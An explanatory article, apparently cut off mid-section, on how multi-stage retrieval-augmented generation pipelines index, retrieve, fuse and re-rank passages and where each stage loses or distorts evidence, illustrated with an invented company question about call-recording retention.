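# Multi-stage retrieval-augmented generation: how indexing, re-ranking and language-model filtering work, and how they distort the evidence

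## What a multi-stage retrieval pipeline does

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A search finds documents relevant to the question, and the model uses them to write its answer instead of relying only on its training. In a multi-stage pipeline, the search has several steps. A fast search selects candidates from the whole collection, a slower model re-orders them, and a language model filters them. Another language model, the generator, then writes the answer.

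Retrieval pipelines fetch documents because a language model's knowledge is fixed when training ends and does not include a client's private files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why further training on the missing material often does not solve this. It requires access to the model's internal weights, which is unavailable for many commercial models, its cost grows with the amount of data, and it can damage abilities the model already had. When a model answers from memory, there is also no source passage for a reader to check the answer against.

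In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) tested how much a system's answers depend on the documents it searches. They built one searchable copy of Wikipedia from December 2016 and another from December 2018, then asked the system who held each of 82 leadership posts that had changed hands in between. When the copy matched the year in question, the system named the right person 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. When it used the 2016 copy to name the 2018 leaders, it was right 4% of the time. Nobody retrained the model between runs, so replacing the documents can update a system's answers without retraining, while leaving old documents in place can make them wrong.

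A retrieval pipeline selects passages because a large collection won't fit in a language model's input. Some models accept more than a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but a million passages of 300 words each come to 300 million words. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) add in *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* that the computation required rises steeply with input length and that longer inputs bring in more irrelevant text.

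### One question, from a million passages to five

An invented example will serve here and in the sections that follow. Staff at a company ask its internal assistant how long the company keeps call recordings. Three documents in the collection bear on the question:

- A page in the staff web handbook, written in 2023, gives the period as 24 months. It has clean headings and clear prose.
- A memo from September 2026 cuts the period to 12 months. Somebody scanned it badly, and the text that came out of the scan is full of errors.
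- A chat thread records an exception: the legal team agreed to keep recordings tied to an open complaint until the complaint closes.

The right answer is 12 months, except for open complaints. The handbook page was correct in 2023 but no longer applies. An assistant could give the page too much weight because it is tidy, present its 24-month figure as the current rule, or give the right figure but cite the wrong document.

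The counts in this table are invented too, though their proportions are ordinary.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Passages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing | The company's documents | Searchable passages | 1,000,000 |
| First-stage retrieval | The question and the index | A candidate set | 100 |
| Re-ranking | The question and the candidate set | The best candidates, in a new order | 10 |
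| LLM filter | The question and the re-ranked passages | The passages judged useful | 5 |
| Generation | The question and the filtered passages | An answer with citations | – |

Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. A program copies the documents, cuts them into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words, and stores each chunk in a form that a search can quickly compare with a question. This copy is called the corpus snapshot, and the search covers nothing newer until the next copy is made. If the last copy dates from August 2026, the search can't find a memo written that September.

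The program can store metadata along with the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to building such systems, recommends keeping headings, timestamps and authorship with each chunk, and later including the source and date of each selected passage in the generator's input. This step is easy to skip, but it matters in the example because a generator that receives "24 months" and "12 months" without dates has little basis for choosing between them.

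First-stage retrieval is fast because most of its computation happens during indexing, before any question arrives. A re-ranker is usually a cross-encoder, a model that takes in the question and one passage together and outputs a relevance score, so it has to process the passages again for every new question. Language models can also re-rank passages, but they need more computation. *Guiding Retrieval using LLM-based Listwise Rankers* (Rathee, MacAvaney and Anand, 2025) reports that a language model called RankZephyr took about 15 seconds to order 50 passages on a single graphics card. At that rate, a million passages would take more than three days per question. Cross-encoders are much quicker, and newer hardware helps, but nobody runs either kind of re-ranker over a whole index while a user waits.

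Pipelines use stages partly to save computation and partly because the search has two conflicting goals. Wang and colleagues note that fetching more passages makes it more likely that the relevant ones are included, but also brings in noise that can mislead the generator. The first stage therefore retrieves many passages so as to miss few relevant ones, and later stages reduce the noise.

Builders choose how many candidates to pass to the next stage based on preference and budget, often settling on between 50 and 200. The generator usually gets far fewer, since every extra passage costs money and can make its answer worse.

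### How the stages came together

Search engines were using slower models to refine rough first results well before language models wrote answers. Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, gave that second step its modern form. In their three-stage pipeline for question answering, a standard word-matching search fetches around a thousand passages, a re-ranker scores each of them, and the top ten or fifty go to the module that produces the answer. Their re-ranker was BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. On MS MARCO, a large set of real search queries, it raised the top score on the public leaderboard from 28.1 to 35.8, while word matching alone scored 16.5. (Each query scores 100 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if that passage is below tenth place, and the scores are averaged.) A year later, Lewis and colleagues combined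 retrieval with a model that writes. Their system searched 21 million Wikipedia chunks of 100 words each and passed the top five or ten to the generator without re-ranking them, which they considered an advantage. Developers brought re-rankers back as their collections and questions became messier. By 2024, developers had added enough other steps that Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Modular RAG*, sorted the field into three designs: "naive" RAG, which indexes, retrieves and generates; "advanced" RAG, which adds steps such as rewriting the question and re-ranking the results; and "modular" RAG, which treats every step as a replaceable part.

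In a modular pipeline, each stage has a fixed interface, an agreed form for its input and output, so an engineer can replace one stage without changing the rest. *Trie-based Experiment Plans for Efficient IR Pipeline Experiments* (2026) describes how every component of PyTerrier, a toolkit for search experiments, takes in a table and returns a table, and how an operator called "then" chains the components. Replacing the re-ranker means changing one name in one line. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) are stricter in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*. Automated tests in LASAGNA, their open-source test framework, check that switching one component does not silently change another.

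Parts that are easy to swap do not necessarily work well together, though. Levy and colleagues combined the three changes that had improved retrieval most when tested one at a time. The separate gains added up to a 47% improvement in ranking quality, but the combined pipeline improved it by 17%. One likely cause is that a re-ranker already provides some of the benefit of another change.

In many newer systems, called "agentic", the language model decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and how often. Tang and colleagues point out that these systems have the same stages as a fixed pipeline, but the model decides their order. An agent asked about call recordings may search three times, but each search uses the same index, including the badly scanned memo.

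### Two scores for a ranked list

Engineers need to evaluate the search separately from the generator. They mostly use two measures, and for both, someone must already have marked which passages are relevant to each test question.

Recall@k is the share of the relevant passages that appear among the first k results:

$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{\text{relevant passages among the first } k}{\text{all relevant passages}}$$

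Recall@k does not depend on the order of the first k results. A relevant passage in 100th place counts as much towards recall@100 as one in first place. This suits the first stage because a re-ranker then reorders the results.

For the re-ranker, order is the whole point. The usual score is nDCG@k, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, which *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) credits to the information scientists Järvelin and Kekäläinen. It starts by giving each passage a credit that shrinks with its position i in the list:

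$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here rel is the relevance grade of the passage at position i, in the simplest case 1 for relevant and 0 for not. First place earns full credit, second place 0.63 and fifth place 0.39. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible ordering, the ideal DCG or IDCG, puts the result between 0 and 1:

$$\text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}$$

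Some papers replace the grade in the numerator with 2^grade − 1. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) does this when testing a search tool for the maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. The two versions agree when the only grades are 0 and 1 but differ with finer grades (a grade of 3 counts as 3 in one and 7 in the other), so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

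Suppose the assistant returns five passages for the call-recordings question, with the handbook page first, the memo second and the chat thread fifth. Count only the memo and the thread as relevant, since the handbook page no longer applies. Then:

$$\text{DCG@5} = \frac{1}{\log_2 3} + \frac{1}{\log_2 6} \approx 0.631 + 0.387 = 1.018$$

$$\text{IDCG@5} = \frac{1}{\log_2 2} + \frac{1}{\log_2 3} \approx 1 + 0.631 = 1.631$$

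$$\text{nDCG@5} \approx \frac{1.018}{1.631} \approx 0.62$$

Recall@5 is a perfect 1, because both relevant passages are there.

Suppose instead that the memo comes first and the chat thread is missing. The nDCG@5 is 1 divided by 1.631, or 0.61, almost the same as before, but recall@5 drops to 0.5. A team that tracked only nDCG would see no real difference between a poorly ordered list and one missing half of the evidence.

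The scores also depend on how the person marking the passages interpreted "relevant". The handbook page is about how long the company keeps call recordings, so a marker who judged by topic would count it as relevant. The original list would then have relevant passages in first, second and fifth place, and its nDCG@5 would rise from 0.62 to 0.95, even though the ranking is the same and the obsolete rule is still first.

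The same gap between order and coverage appears at scale in TREC, a long-running series of public search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that one entry from the group UTokyo had an nDCG@30 of 0.68, but its first 100 results contained only 22% of the relevant passages. This low figure is less serious than it looks, because the test questions were broad and a broad question can easily have more than 100 relevant passages.

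### What an early stage drops stays lost

Re-ranking cannot recover a passage that an earlier stage dropped. If the first search returns 100 candidates, a better re-ranker can raise recall@10 by moving a relevant passage from 60th place to 6th, but it cannot raise recall@100.

Rathee and colleagues call this the bounded recall problem. For 43 test questions, they took the top 50 passages from a word-matching search and had four different language models re-rank them. The nDCG@10 ranged from 0.62 with the weakest re-ranker to 0.70 with the strongest, but recall@50 was 0.389 for all four because they were reordering the same 50 passages. When the researchers replaced the first stage with a search that compares meanings rather than words, recall@50 rose to 0.506. GPT-3.5, which had been the weakest re-ranker, then reached an nDCG@10 of 0.76, higher than the much stronger GPT-4o had scored with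 the poorer candidates. At least on these questions, improving the first stage helped more than using a better re-ranker.

A pipeline can recover passages that the first search missed by going back to the collection. Rathee and colleagues did this with a map, prepared in advance, of which passages resemble each other. Whenever the re-ranker rated a passage highly, their method added that passage's neighbours from the map, including ones the first search had missed. With GPT-4o as the re-ranker, recall@50 rose from 0.389 to 0.498 with the same number of calls to the language model. An agent that searches again with different words also goes back to the collection. The neighbour method works only if something close to the missing passage has already been found, and an agent needs some sign that something is missing.

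The generator can sometimes make up for a failed retrieval with what it learned in training. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system that Lewis and colleagues built was still right 11.8% of the time on one set of questions that people had typed into Google. Those questions were about public facts, which the model could have seen in training. A company's internal rule on call recordings is unlikely to have been in the training data. If scanning errors leave the memo in 140th place and the candidate set stops at 100, the re-ranker will probably put the handbook page at or near the top, and the filter will keep it. The generator will then answer "24 months" and cite that page, which does give that figure.

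## Building the index and finding candidates

An ingestion program builds the index by parsing each file into text, cutting the text into chunks, attaching metadata, computing an embedding for each chunk and storing the results. Any of these steps can lose information, and the later stages can rarely detect the loss because they read the index rather than the original file.

### Turning files into text

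The handbook page in the call-recordings example is a web page, so its text is already machine-readable. The scanned memo is only a picture, and a parser has to recognise the characters (optical character recognition, or OCR), work out their reading order and rebuild any tables.

Parsers are still less accurate when the image is poor. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 of them on 1,475 pages, each in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a "real" version made by photographing prints, photocopies or screens, or by compressing screenshots. On average, parsers scored 11.6 points out of 100 lower on the real versions than on the clean ones, and the best parser averaged 79.7 across all three versions. The score combines text, formulas and tables, so accuracy might drop less for a memo in plain prose.

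A parser can also score highly despite a serious error. The usual measures compare the whole output with the correct text, so one wrong digit on a long page hardly affects the score, even if it turned the memo's "12 months" into "72 months". *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a parser that invented an entire table of percentages. An older measure gave that output 98.6 out of 100, the same score as a correct output. The paper's own measure, which penalises errors by how badly they could mislead a reader, gave them 58.7 and 100. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, whose own parser tops their ranking.

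A parser can lose information even when it reads every character correctly. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract that set a delivery deadline of 60 days, with an earlier figure of 90 struck through. The parser kept the text but dropped the strikethrough, leaving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model that received this text attributed the wording to "drafting errors" in the contract.

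They then ran 570 difficult documents through ten parsers and a question-answering pipeline. On documents where colour, underlining or strikethrough carried meaning, the parsers averaged 82.9% accuracy but the pipeline answered only 52.8% of questions correctly. On watermarked documents, parsing accuracy was similar (80.5%), but the pipeline answered 90.2% of questions correctly. A smudged word can often be inferred from its neighbours, whereas the surrounding text doesn't show that a number was crossed out. Tables that ran across pages scored poorly on both measures (40.7% and 63.8%), since a parser that splits such a table can leave figures on the second page without their column headings.

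### Cutting text into chunks

Chunk size is a compromise. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) notes that larger chunks carry more context but also more irrelevant text, while smaller ones are easier to retrieve but may not make sense alone. By default, it fills each chunk with whole sentences up to 256 tokens, a little under 200 English words.

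Any chunk boundary can separate a statement from its qualifier. For example, one chunk of the chat thread might end with "Legal wants us to keep recordings tied to an open complaint" and the next might begin with "but only until the complaint closes". If the generator receives only the first chunk, its answer could be that staff should keep those recordings forever.

One common precaution is overlap, where each chunk repeats the end of the one before (64 tokens in the medical study). Another is "small-to-big" retrieval, which searches 128-token pieces but passes on the 256-token chunk around the matching piece. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) uses overlap when checking claims against sources, because two neighbouring sentences may support a claim only when read together. However, in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies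 for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani (2026) varied the overlap on a large set of real search questions and found that it brought no measurable benefit and that indexing required more resources. Those questions mostly have short factual answers, so a lost qualifier would seldom have changed the score. The result might be different for a collection of rules and exceptions.

Bennani also found that, up to about 5,000 tokens, simple sentence-based chunks did as well as "semantic" chunks, which a program cuts where the topic seems to change. Chunking mattered more in a clinical test cited in *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026), where 50% of answers were at least somewhat accurate with fixed-size chunks and 87% with chunks that adapted to the text.

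That paper also describes two ways to restore some of the context a chunk loses when its document is split. Contextual retrieval adds a note about the whole document to each chunk before embedding it. For example, "The period is now 12 months" might gain the words "From a memo on call recordings". Late chunking runs the whole document through the embedding model, then averages the results within each chunk, so each chunk's embedding reflects the text around it.

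Clean-up rules cause losses too. The pipeline in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) discards chunks of fewer than 20 tokens, which removes stray headings and page numbers. It would also discard a chat message reading "Fine, keep them until the complaint closes" if that message formed its own chunk. Before running any search, the study records whether the known answer to each test question is still present in the chunks, an easy check that other teams could copy.

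### Attaching dates, titles and sources

The search stage, like the generator, needs dates to tell a current rule from an obsolete one. *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (2026) notes that search by embeddings alone can handle time poorly.

Titles and sources are usually easy to record, but dates are harder because a file can have several. The memo has "September 2026" printed at the top, but if the parser garbles that line, the program may fall back on the scan's upload date or store no date. The handbook page has a "last modified" date, which changes whenever an editor fixes a typo. An index could therefore show the 2023 rule as newer than the memo that replaced it. A wrong date is arguably worse than a missing one, because a later stage that favors recent documents will use it.

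### Turning chunks into vectors

The program next runs each chunk through an embedding model, which outputs a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 2,560 numbers. Search by comparing these vectors goes by the name of dense retrieval. The standard design is the bi-encoder, in which one encoder handles passages, another handles questions (often it's the same model), and neither sees the other's input. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, write the score of a passage d for a question q as an inner product:

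$$s(q,d) = \langle E(q), x_d \rangle = \sum_{j} E(q)_j \, x_{d,j}$$

E(q) is the question's vector and x_d is the passage's vector. The system multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products to get a score. Most models scale every vector to length 1, so the score runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between them.

Because x_d doesn't depend on the question, the program can compute it during indexing and reuse it for every question. But this means the encoder has to summarise each passage without access to the question.

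The encoders learn from pairs of questions and relevant passages. Training pulls each question's vector towards its relevant passage and pushes it away from the others, which is why researchers call the objective a contrastive loss. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, use the common version, InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \frac{\sum_{r \in R_i} \exp(s(q_i, r)/\tau)}{\sum_{d \in D} \exp(s(q_i, d)/\tau)}$$

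M is the number of questions, R_i is the set of passages relevant to question i, and D is the set of all passages in the comparison. In ordinary training, D usually contains only the passages in the current batch. The temperature τ is a small number that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in score.

For example, with τ at 0.1, a question might have one relevant passage that scores 0.8 and two others that score 0.6 and 0.3. The fraction is then e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶ + e³), or about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the relevant passage and its closest rival swap scores, the fraction falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13. Training adjusts the encoders to reduce the loss. Any feature that separates relevant passages from the rest will reduce it, even one unrelated to whether a passage answers the question.

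### Searching without checking every passage

A million vectors of 768 numbers take about 3 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Comparing a question with all of them requires 768 million multiplications. One machine can handle that, but the amount of computation becomes a problem with hundreds of millions of passages or many simultaneous users. Most vector databases therefore offer approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines a small part of the index and usually finds most of the best matches.

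A widely used method is HNSW, short for hierarchical navigable small world. It arranges the passages in a graph with several layers. The bottom layer contains every passage, and each layer above contains a random sample of the one below. If each sample keeps one passage in 16, a million passages thin out to about 62,500, then 3,900, then 240, then 15. Within each layer, the program links every passage to a few others with similar vectors. A search then goes as follows:

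1. Start from a fixed passage on the top layer and compute its score for the question.
2. Score the passages linked to it and move to the best one. Repeat until no linked passage scores higher.
3. Drop to the same passage on the layer below and continue from there, down to the bottom layer.
4. On the bottom layer, keep a list of the best passages found so far, say 200. Take the highest-scoring one whose links the search hasn't yet followed, score its neighbours, and add any that are good enough to make the list.
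5. Stop when the list is full and every passage still waiting scores lower than the worst one on it. Return the top 100.

The sparse upper layers let the search cross the collection in a few long jumps, and the dense bottom layer lets it examine the nearby passages in detail. The search scores a few thousand passages instead of a million, but it can miss a good passage if no chain of links through high-scoring passages leads there. A longer list in step 4 reduces these misses but takes more time. Engineers can measure the loss by running an exact search on a sample of questions and comparing the results. If the exact search misses the passage too, the embedding is at fault, and adjusting the graph won't help.

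### Keyword search and rank fusion

Most pipelines also search by words. For each word, the index stores a list of the passages that contain it, and a formula called BM25 scores those passages:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{f(t,d)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here f(t,d) is the number of times the word t appears in passage d, |d| is the passage's length and L is the average passage length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for rare words. In one common version, a word found in 500 of a million passages has an IDF of 7.6, while one found in 400,000 has an IDF of 0.9. The fraction increases each time the word is repeated, but by less each time. For a passage of average length, with k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, it is 0.53 for one occurrence, 0.69 for two and 0.92 for ten. The b term lowers the scores of long passages because they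 contain more words of every kind.

BM25 and dense search miss different matches. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026), which describes a system for finding software tools, uses BM25 to match exact names such as "create_pull_request" and dense search to match paraphrases such as "open a new GitHub PR". BM25 doesn't match synonyms or misspellings. Dense search can miss names and product codes that seldom appeared in its encoder's training data.

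Combining the two takes some care, because a BM25 score might be 14 and an inner product can't exceed 1. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) ignores the scores and uses only the positions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, with the constant k usually set to 60:

$$\text{RRF}(d) = \sum_{r} \frac{1}{k + \text{rank}_r(d)}$$

The sum runs over the ranked lists. A passage in 5th place on both lists gets 1/65 + 1/65, or 0.031. A passage in 1st place on one and 40th on the other gets 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.026, so the passage ranked fairly high by both searches comes out ahead. The constant makes this preference strong. A passage in 61st place on both lists (0.01653) narrowly beats one that is first on one list and missing from the other (0.01639).

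That is a good trade when the two searches are about equally reliable. When one is much weaker, its list pushes good results from the other down the ranking. Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, tested this on seven public collections of between 3,600 and 523,000 documents. Averaged over all questions, RRF ranked documents worse than dense search alone on five of the seven. The two searches were closely matched on both collections where RRF helped. On one of them, a set of biomedical papers about COVID-19, BM25 had an nDCG@10 of 0.656, dense search 0.666, and RRF 0.801.

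Rescaling the scores to a common range and averaging them, with 70% of the weight on dense search, beat dense search alone on all seven collections. But this method ranked the results worse than dense search alone for between 8% and 21% of questions, and RRF did so for 15% to 33%. Most of the damage was to the order of the results, which a re-ranker may be able to fix, but some questions lost a relevant document from the top ten. Software such as Elasticsearch and Azure AI Search recommends RRF, so many teams probably use it without comparing the two searches on their own documents.

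### What dense search prefers

Dense search is supposed to match meaning, but its scores also depend on a passage's length, layout and exact wording. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, measured these effects with pairs of documents that differed in one respect. They took Wikipedia articles in which people had already marked the sentence that stated each fact, turned the facts into questions, and built 250 pairs for each test. In the tests of length, position and wording, both documents contained the answer, so an ideal retriever would have scored them about equally.

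- For length, one document was the single sentence with the answer, and the other was the same sentence followed by the rest of the article. Retrievers preferred the short one.
- For position, the answer sentence came either first or later in the document. Retrievers preferred it first.
- For literal matching, the document used either the same form of a name as the question or another form, such as "Seyhun" or "Houshang Seyhoun". Retrievers preferred the exact match.

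The models also favoured documents that repeated the name in the question, though less strongly. In a separate test where only one document in each pair contained the answer, most of the models favoured that document, but often less consistently than they favoured short documents or early answers.

The researchers then tested whether these preferences outweighed the presence of an answer. In each pair of documents, one contained the answer in a sentence surrounded by unrelated text, while the other repeated the name from the question but didn't contain the answer. Across eight retrievers, the document with the answer scored higher in between 0.4% and 8% of the pairs. GPT-4o was right 93.6% of the time when it received that document, so the answer was easy for a model to find in the text.

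This test was deliberately adversarial, since few real documents open by stating their subject's name twice in a row. Most of the retrievers also date from 2021 to 2023. But the preference for early text has persisted. *PosIR* (2026), a test set that separates the effects of position and length, found it across the embedding models tested. The preference grew stronger in longer documents, which is a reason to keep chunks short.

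Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is compression, because unrelated sentences dilute the relevant one when an encoder reduces a passage to one vector. They also cite earlier work in which the preference for early text appeared during contrastive training and grew with further training on MS MARCO, a set of search queries. Some retrievers also favour text written by language models, according to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026).

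### Rewriting the question

Many pipelines have a language model rewrite the question before the search. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this removes the preferences, using the same kind of document pairs with five rewriting methods and six retrievers. The simplest method asks the model for a clearer version of the question. HyDE has the model write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then searches for real passages close to it. Query2Doc adds such a passage to the original question.

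Simple rewriting cut the average measure of bias the most, by 54%, compared with 20% for HyDE and 30% for Query2Doc. The measure was a t-statistic, the average difference in score between the two documents divided by the standard error of that difference, so rewriting can lower it by shrinking the preference or by making the scores noisier. To tell which had happened, the researchers checked how closely scores followed each feature across the documents. After simple rewriting, scores followed the position of the answer several times more closely than before, so for position at least, the apparent improvement came from noise.

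The hostile test showed the same pattern. A retriever called COCO-DR initially chose the document with the answer in 2% of pairs. Simple rewriting raised this to 3.6%, HyDE to 20%, and a version of HyDE whose language model had trained further on the source article to 26%. A live system couldn't easily use that extra training, because nobody knows in advance which document holds the answer. The other two retrievers in this test never exceeded 5.2% with any method.

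HyDE is also risky when the rules have changed. A language model asked about call recordings would probably write a tidy policy paragraph with a made-up retention period. That paragraph would resemble the handbook page more than a badly scanned memo.

### Does the size of a vector limit what it can find?

Weller and colleagues asked whether some searches are impossible for any bi-encoder, however well trained. Suppose a collection has n passages, and users might want any possible set of k of them as the top results. Each set needs its own question vector, one that scores all k members above everything else by a clear margin. Those question vectors can't be too close together, and only so many well-separated vectors fit in a space of d dimensions. The result is a lower bound on d:

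$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

The required gap in score is 2γ. With a gap of 0.2 and a million passages, a system would need at least 425 dimensions to be able to return every possible set of 100 passages, and at least 3,296 for every possible set of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000.

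The same team built a test called LIMIT to see whether this matters in practice. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?". Every question has exactly two right answers, and the answers cover nearly every possible pair of 46 people. Leading embedding models struggled to reach 20% recall@100, while BM25 was close to perfect. But BM25's advantage depended on the questions and documents sharing words. In a version with only the 46 people, replacing the items in the documents with synonyms cut BM25's score by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one embedding model.

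The theorem is correct, but it doesn't explain these failures very well. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46-person version if a computer adjusts the vectors directly to fit the answers, and the models that failed had at least 1,024. On 20 datasets, Wikum and colleagues kept each model's passage vectors fixed and used the known answers to search for the best possible question vector. On nearly every dataset, they found question vectors that would have given at least 95% recall, but the ones the question encoders actually produced rarely reached 50%.

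That 95% is a generous ceiling, since for a question with one relevant passage, the passage's own vector would be enough. Still, it suggests that the main difficulty is getting from a question's words to the right point in the space. Extra training didn't fix this. One model learned its LIMIT training questions perfectly but reached only 6.8% recall on new questions about the same 46 people. A multi-vector model, which stores a vector for every token and matches the question's words one by one, reached 99.8% after the same kind of training. Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some collections, a single vector would have to be exponentially larger than a set of vectors to rank the passages correctly. Multi-vector search takes more storage and computation, which is one reason most systems still use single vectors.

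The question about call recordings needs only two documents, so the dimension limit is unlikely to affect it. The biases toward short, early and literal matches are more likely to cause problems.

### What happens to the scanned memo

Suppose the parser turns the memo's heading, "Retention of call recordings", into "Retentlon of ca11 recordlngs". BM25 finds neither "call" nor "recordings" and leaves the memo out of its top 100. Dense search might still rank the memo 80th, because the rest of it contains enough readable words to suggest its subject.

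Suppose the system then fuses the two lists of 100, and 40 passages appear on both. Each of those scores at least 1/160 + 1/160, or 0.0125, while the memo scores 1/140, or about 0.007. All 40 therefore place ahead of the memo, as do roughly 50 passages from each list that appear only on that list but at a higher rank than the memo's. The memo ends up in about 140th place, outside a candidate set of 100, although dense search alone would have kept it.

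The handbook page does well at every step because its text is clean, its heading uses the same words as the question, and the 24-month figure is in the first sentence. It could easily rank first on both lists, which would give it the highest possible score, 0.033.

Enlarging the candidate set or giving dense search more weight would bring the memo in, but either change would also affect every other question. Parsing the memo again with a better tool would change only that document. With its words spelled correctly, the memo might rank tenth on both lists, which would give it a score of 0.029 and a place near the top of the candidate set.

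## Re-ranking candidates with a cross-encoder

A cross-encoder, unlike a bi-encoder, takes in the question and one candidate passage as a single text, so it can compare individual words in the question with those in the passage.

### From two texts to one score

Most cross-encoders are transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and today's language models. The program builds one sequence of tokens: a start marker, the question, a separator, the passage and a second separator. Lakshminath and S (2026), in *Transforming LLMs into Efficient Cross-Encoders via Knowledge Distillation for RAG Reranking*, write the score as:

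$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sigma(W z + b)$$

Here z is the last layer's output vector for the start marker, and W and b are numbers learned in training. They reduce z to a single raw score, which can be positive or negative. The function σ is either a sigmoid, which maps the raw score to the range from 0 to 1, or a linear function, which doesn't confine it to that range.

The words meet in the attention layers. For every pair of tokens i and j, each layer computes a weight:

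$$a_{ij} = \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The vectors u and v come from the two tokens, and m is their length. The layer rescales the weights for token i so that they add up to 1, then uses them to mix information from the other tokens into token i. In the call-recordings example, "how long" in the question can draw directly on "24 months" in the handbook page. A bi-encoder compresses "24 months" into a general summary of the page before the page is compared with the question.

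### Pointwise and listwise training

A cross-encoder learns from questions paired with relevant and irrelevant passages. The irrelevant ones are usually "hard negatives", passages that a first-stage search ranked highly but nobody marked as relevant. *State Space Models are Strong Text Rerankers* (2024) describes a typical setup, with seven negatives for each relevant document, drawn at random from BM25's top 100. These negatives mostly share the question's vocabulary, so the model has to learn more than the topic to distinguish them from relevant passages.

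Pointwise training treats each pair as a separate yes-or-no question. With y equal to 1 for a relevant passage and 0 for any other, and p as the sigmoid of the raw score s, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\sum_i \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \right]$$

Listwise training compares the passages for one question with each other. A common version has the same form as the contrastive loss for bi-encoders:

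$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_+)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

Here s₊ is the score of the relevant passage, and the sum covers the whole group. Suppose the relevant passage scores 2 and three negatives score 1, 0 and −1. The pointwise loss is 2.45 and the listwise loss is 0.44. Adding 5 to every score raises the pointwise loss to 15.0, because the negatives now score as relevant. The listwise loss stays at 0.44 because the gaps between the scores are the same.

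Nogueira and Cho's 2019 BERT re-ranker used pointwise training. In *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025) describe later models, such as RankT5, that use ranking losses instead. Either kind can order a candidate set well, but a listwise loss does not train the model to produce scores that are comparable between questions.

### Why it can score 100 candidates but not a million

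The number of passes through the model equals the number of candidates. Yang and Zhao (2026), in *RidgeRank*, timed several re-rankers on one Nvidia A100 graphics card. One with 0.6 billion parameters took 282 milliseconds to score the text of 20 pages, or about 14 milliseconds per page. At that rate:

- 100 candidates take 1.4 seconds.
- A million take 14,100 seconds, or almost four hours, for a single question.

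If the million were split between 100 cards, the user would still wait more than two minutes. Short chunks are faster than full pages, and smaller models are faster still, but neither saving is nearly enough to close a gap of 10,000 to 1. In the speed tests in *RenderRank* (2026), a re-ranker with 150 million parameters had nearly five times the throughput of one with 4 billion.

Prices lead to the same conclusion. In *Decision Models as Rerankers*, Gruber (2026) used an inexpensive commercial model to score 100 short passages, one at a time, for one question. This took about 20,000 input tokens and cost $0.0004. At that rate, scoring a million passages would take about 200 million tokens and cost $4 per question.

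### What a trained cross-encoder computes

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, examined the internal workings of one widely used cross-encoder, a 12-layer version of MiniLM trained on MS MARCO search queries. They found a computation much like BM25, the keyword formula from the 1990s, even though a cross-encoder could in principle learn almost any relation between a question and a passage.

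The researchers built pairs of passages that differed in one small way. One passage might read "Quebec is a small city in Canada", and the other might add "Quebec" or "Toronto" at the end. They ran the model on both, copied the output of one attention head (a unit within an attention layer) from the second run into the first, and measured how the score changed. They repeated this backwards from the final score and found which heads passed on which information.

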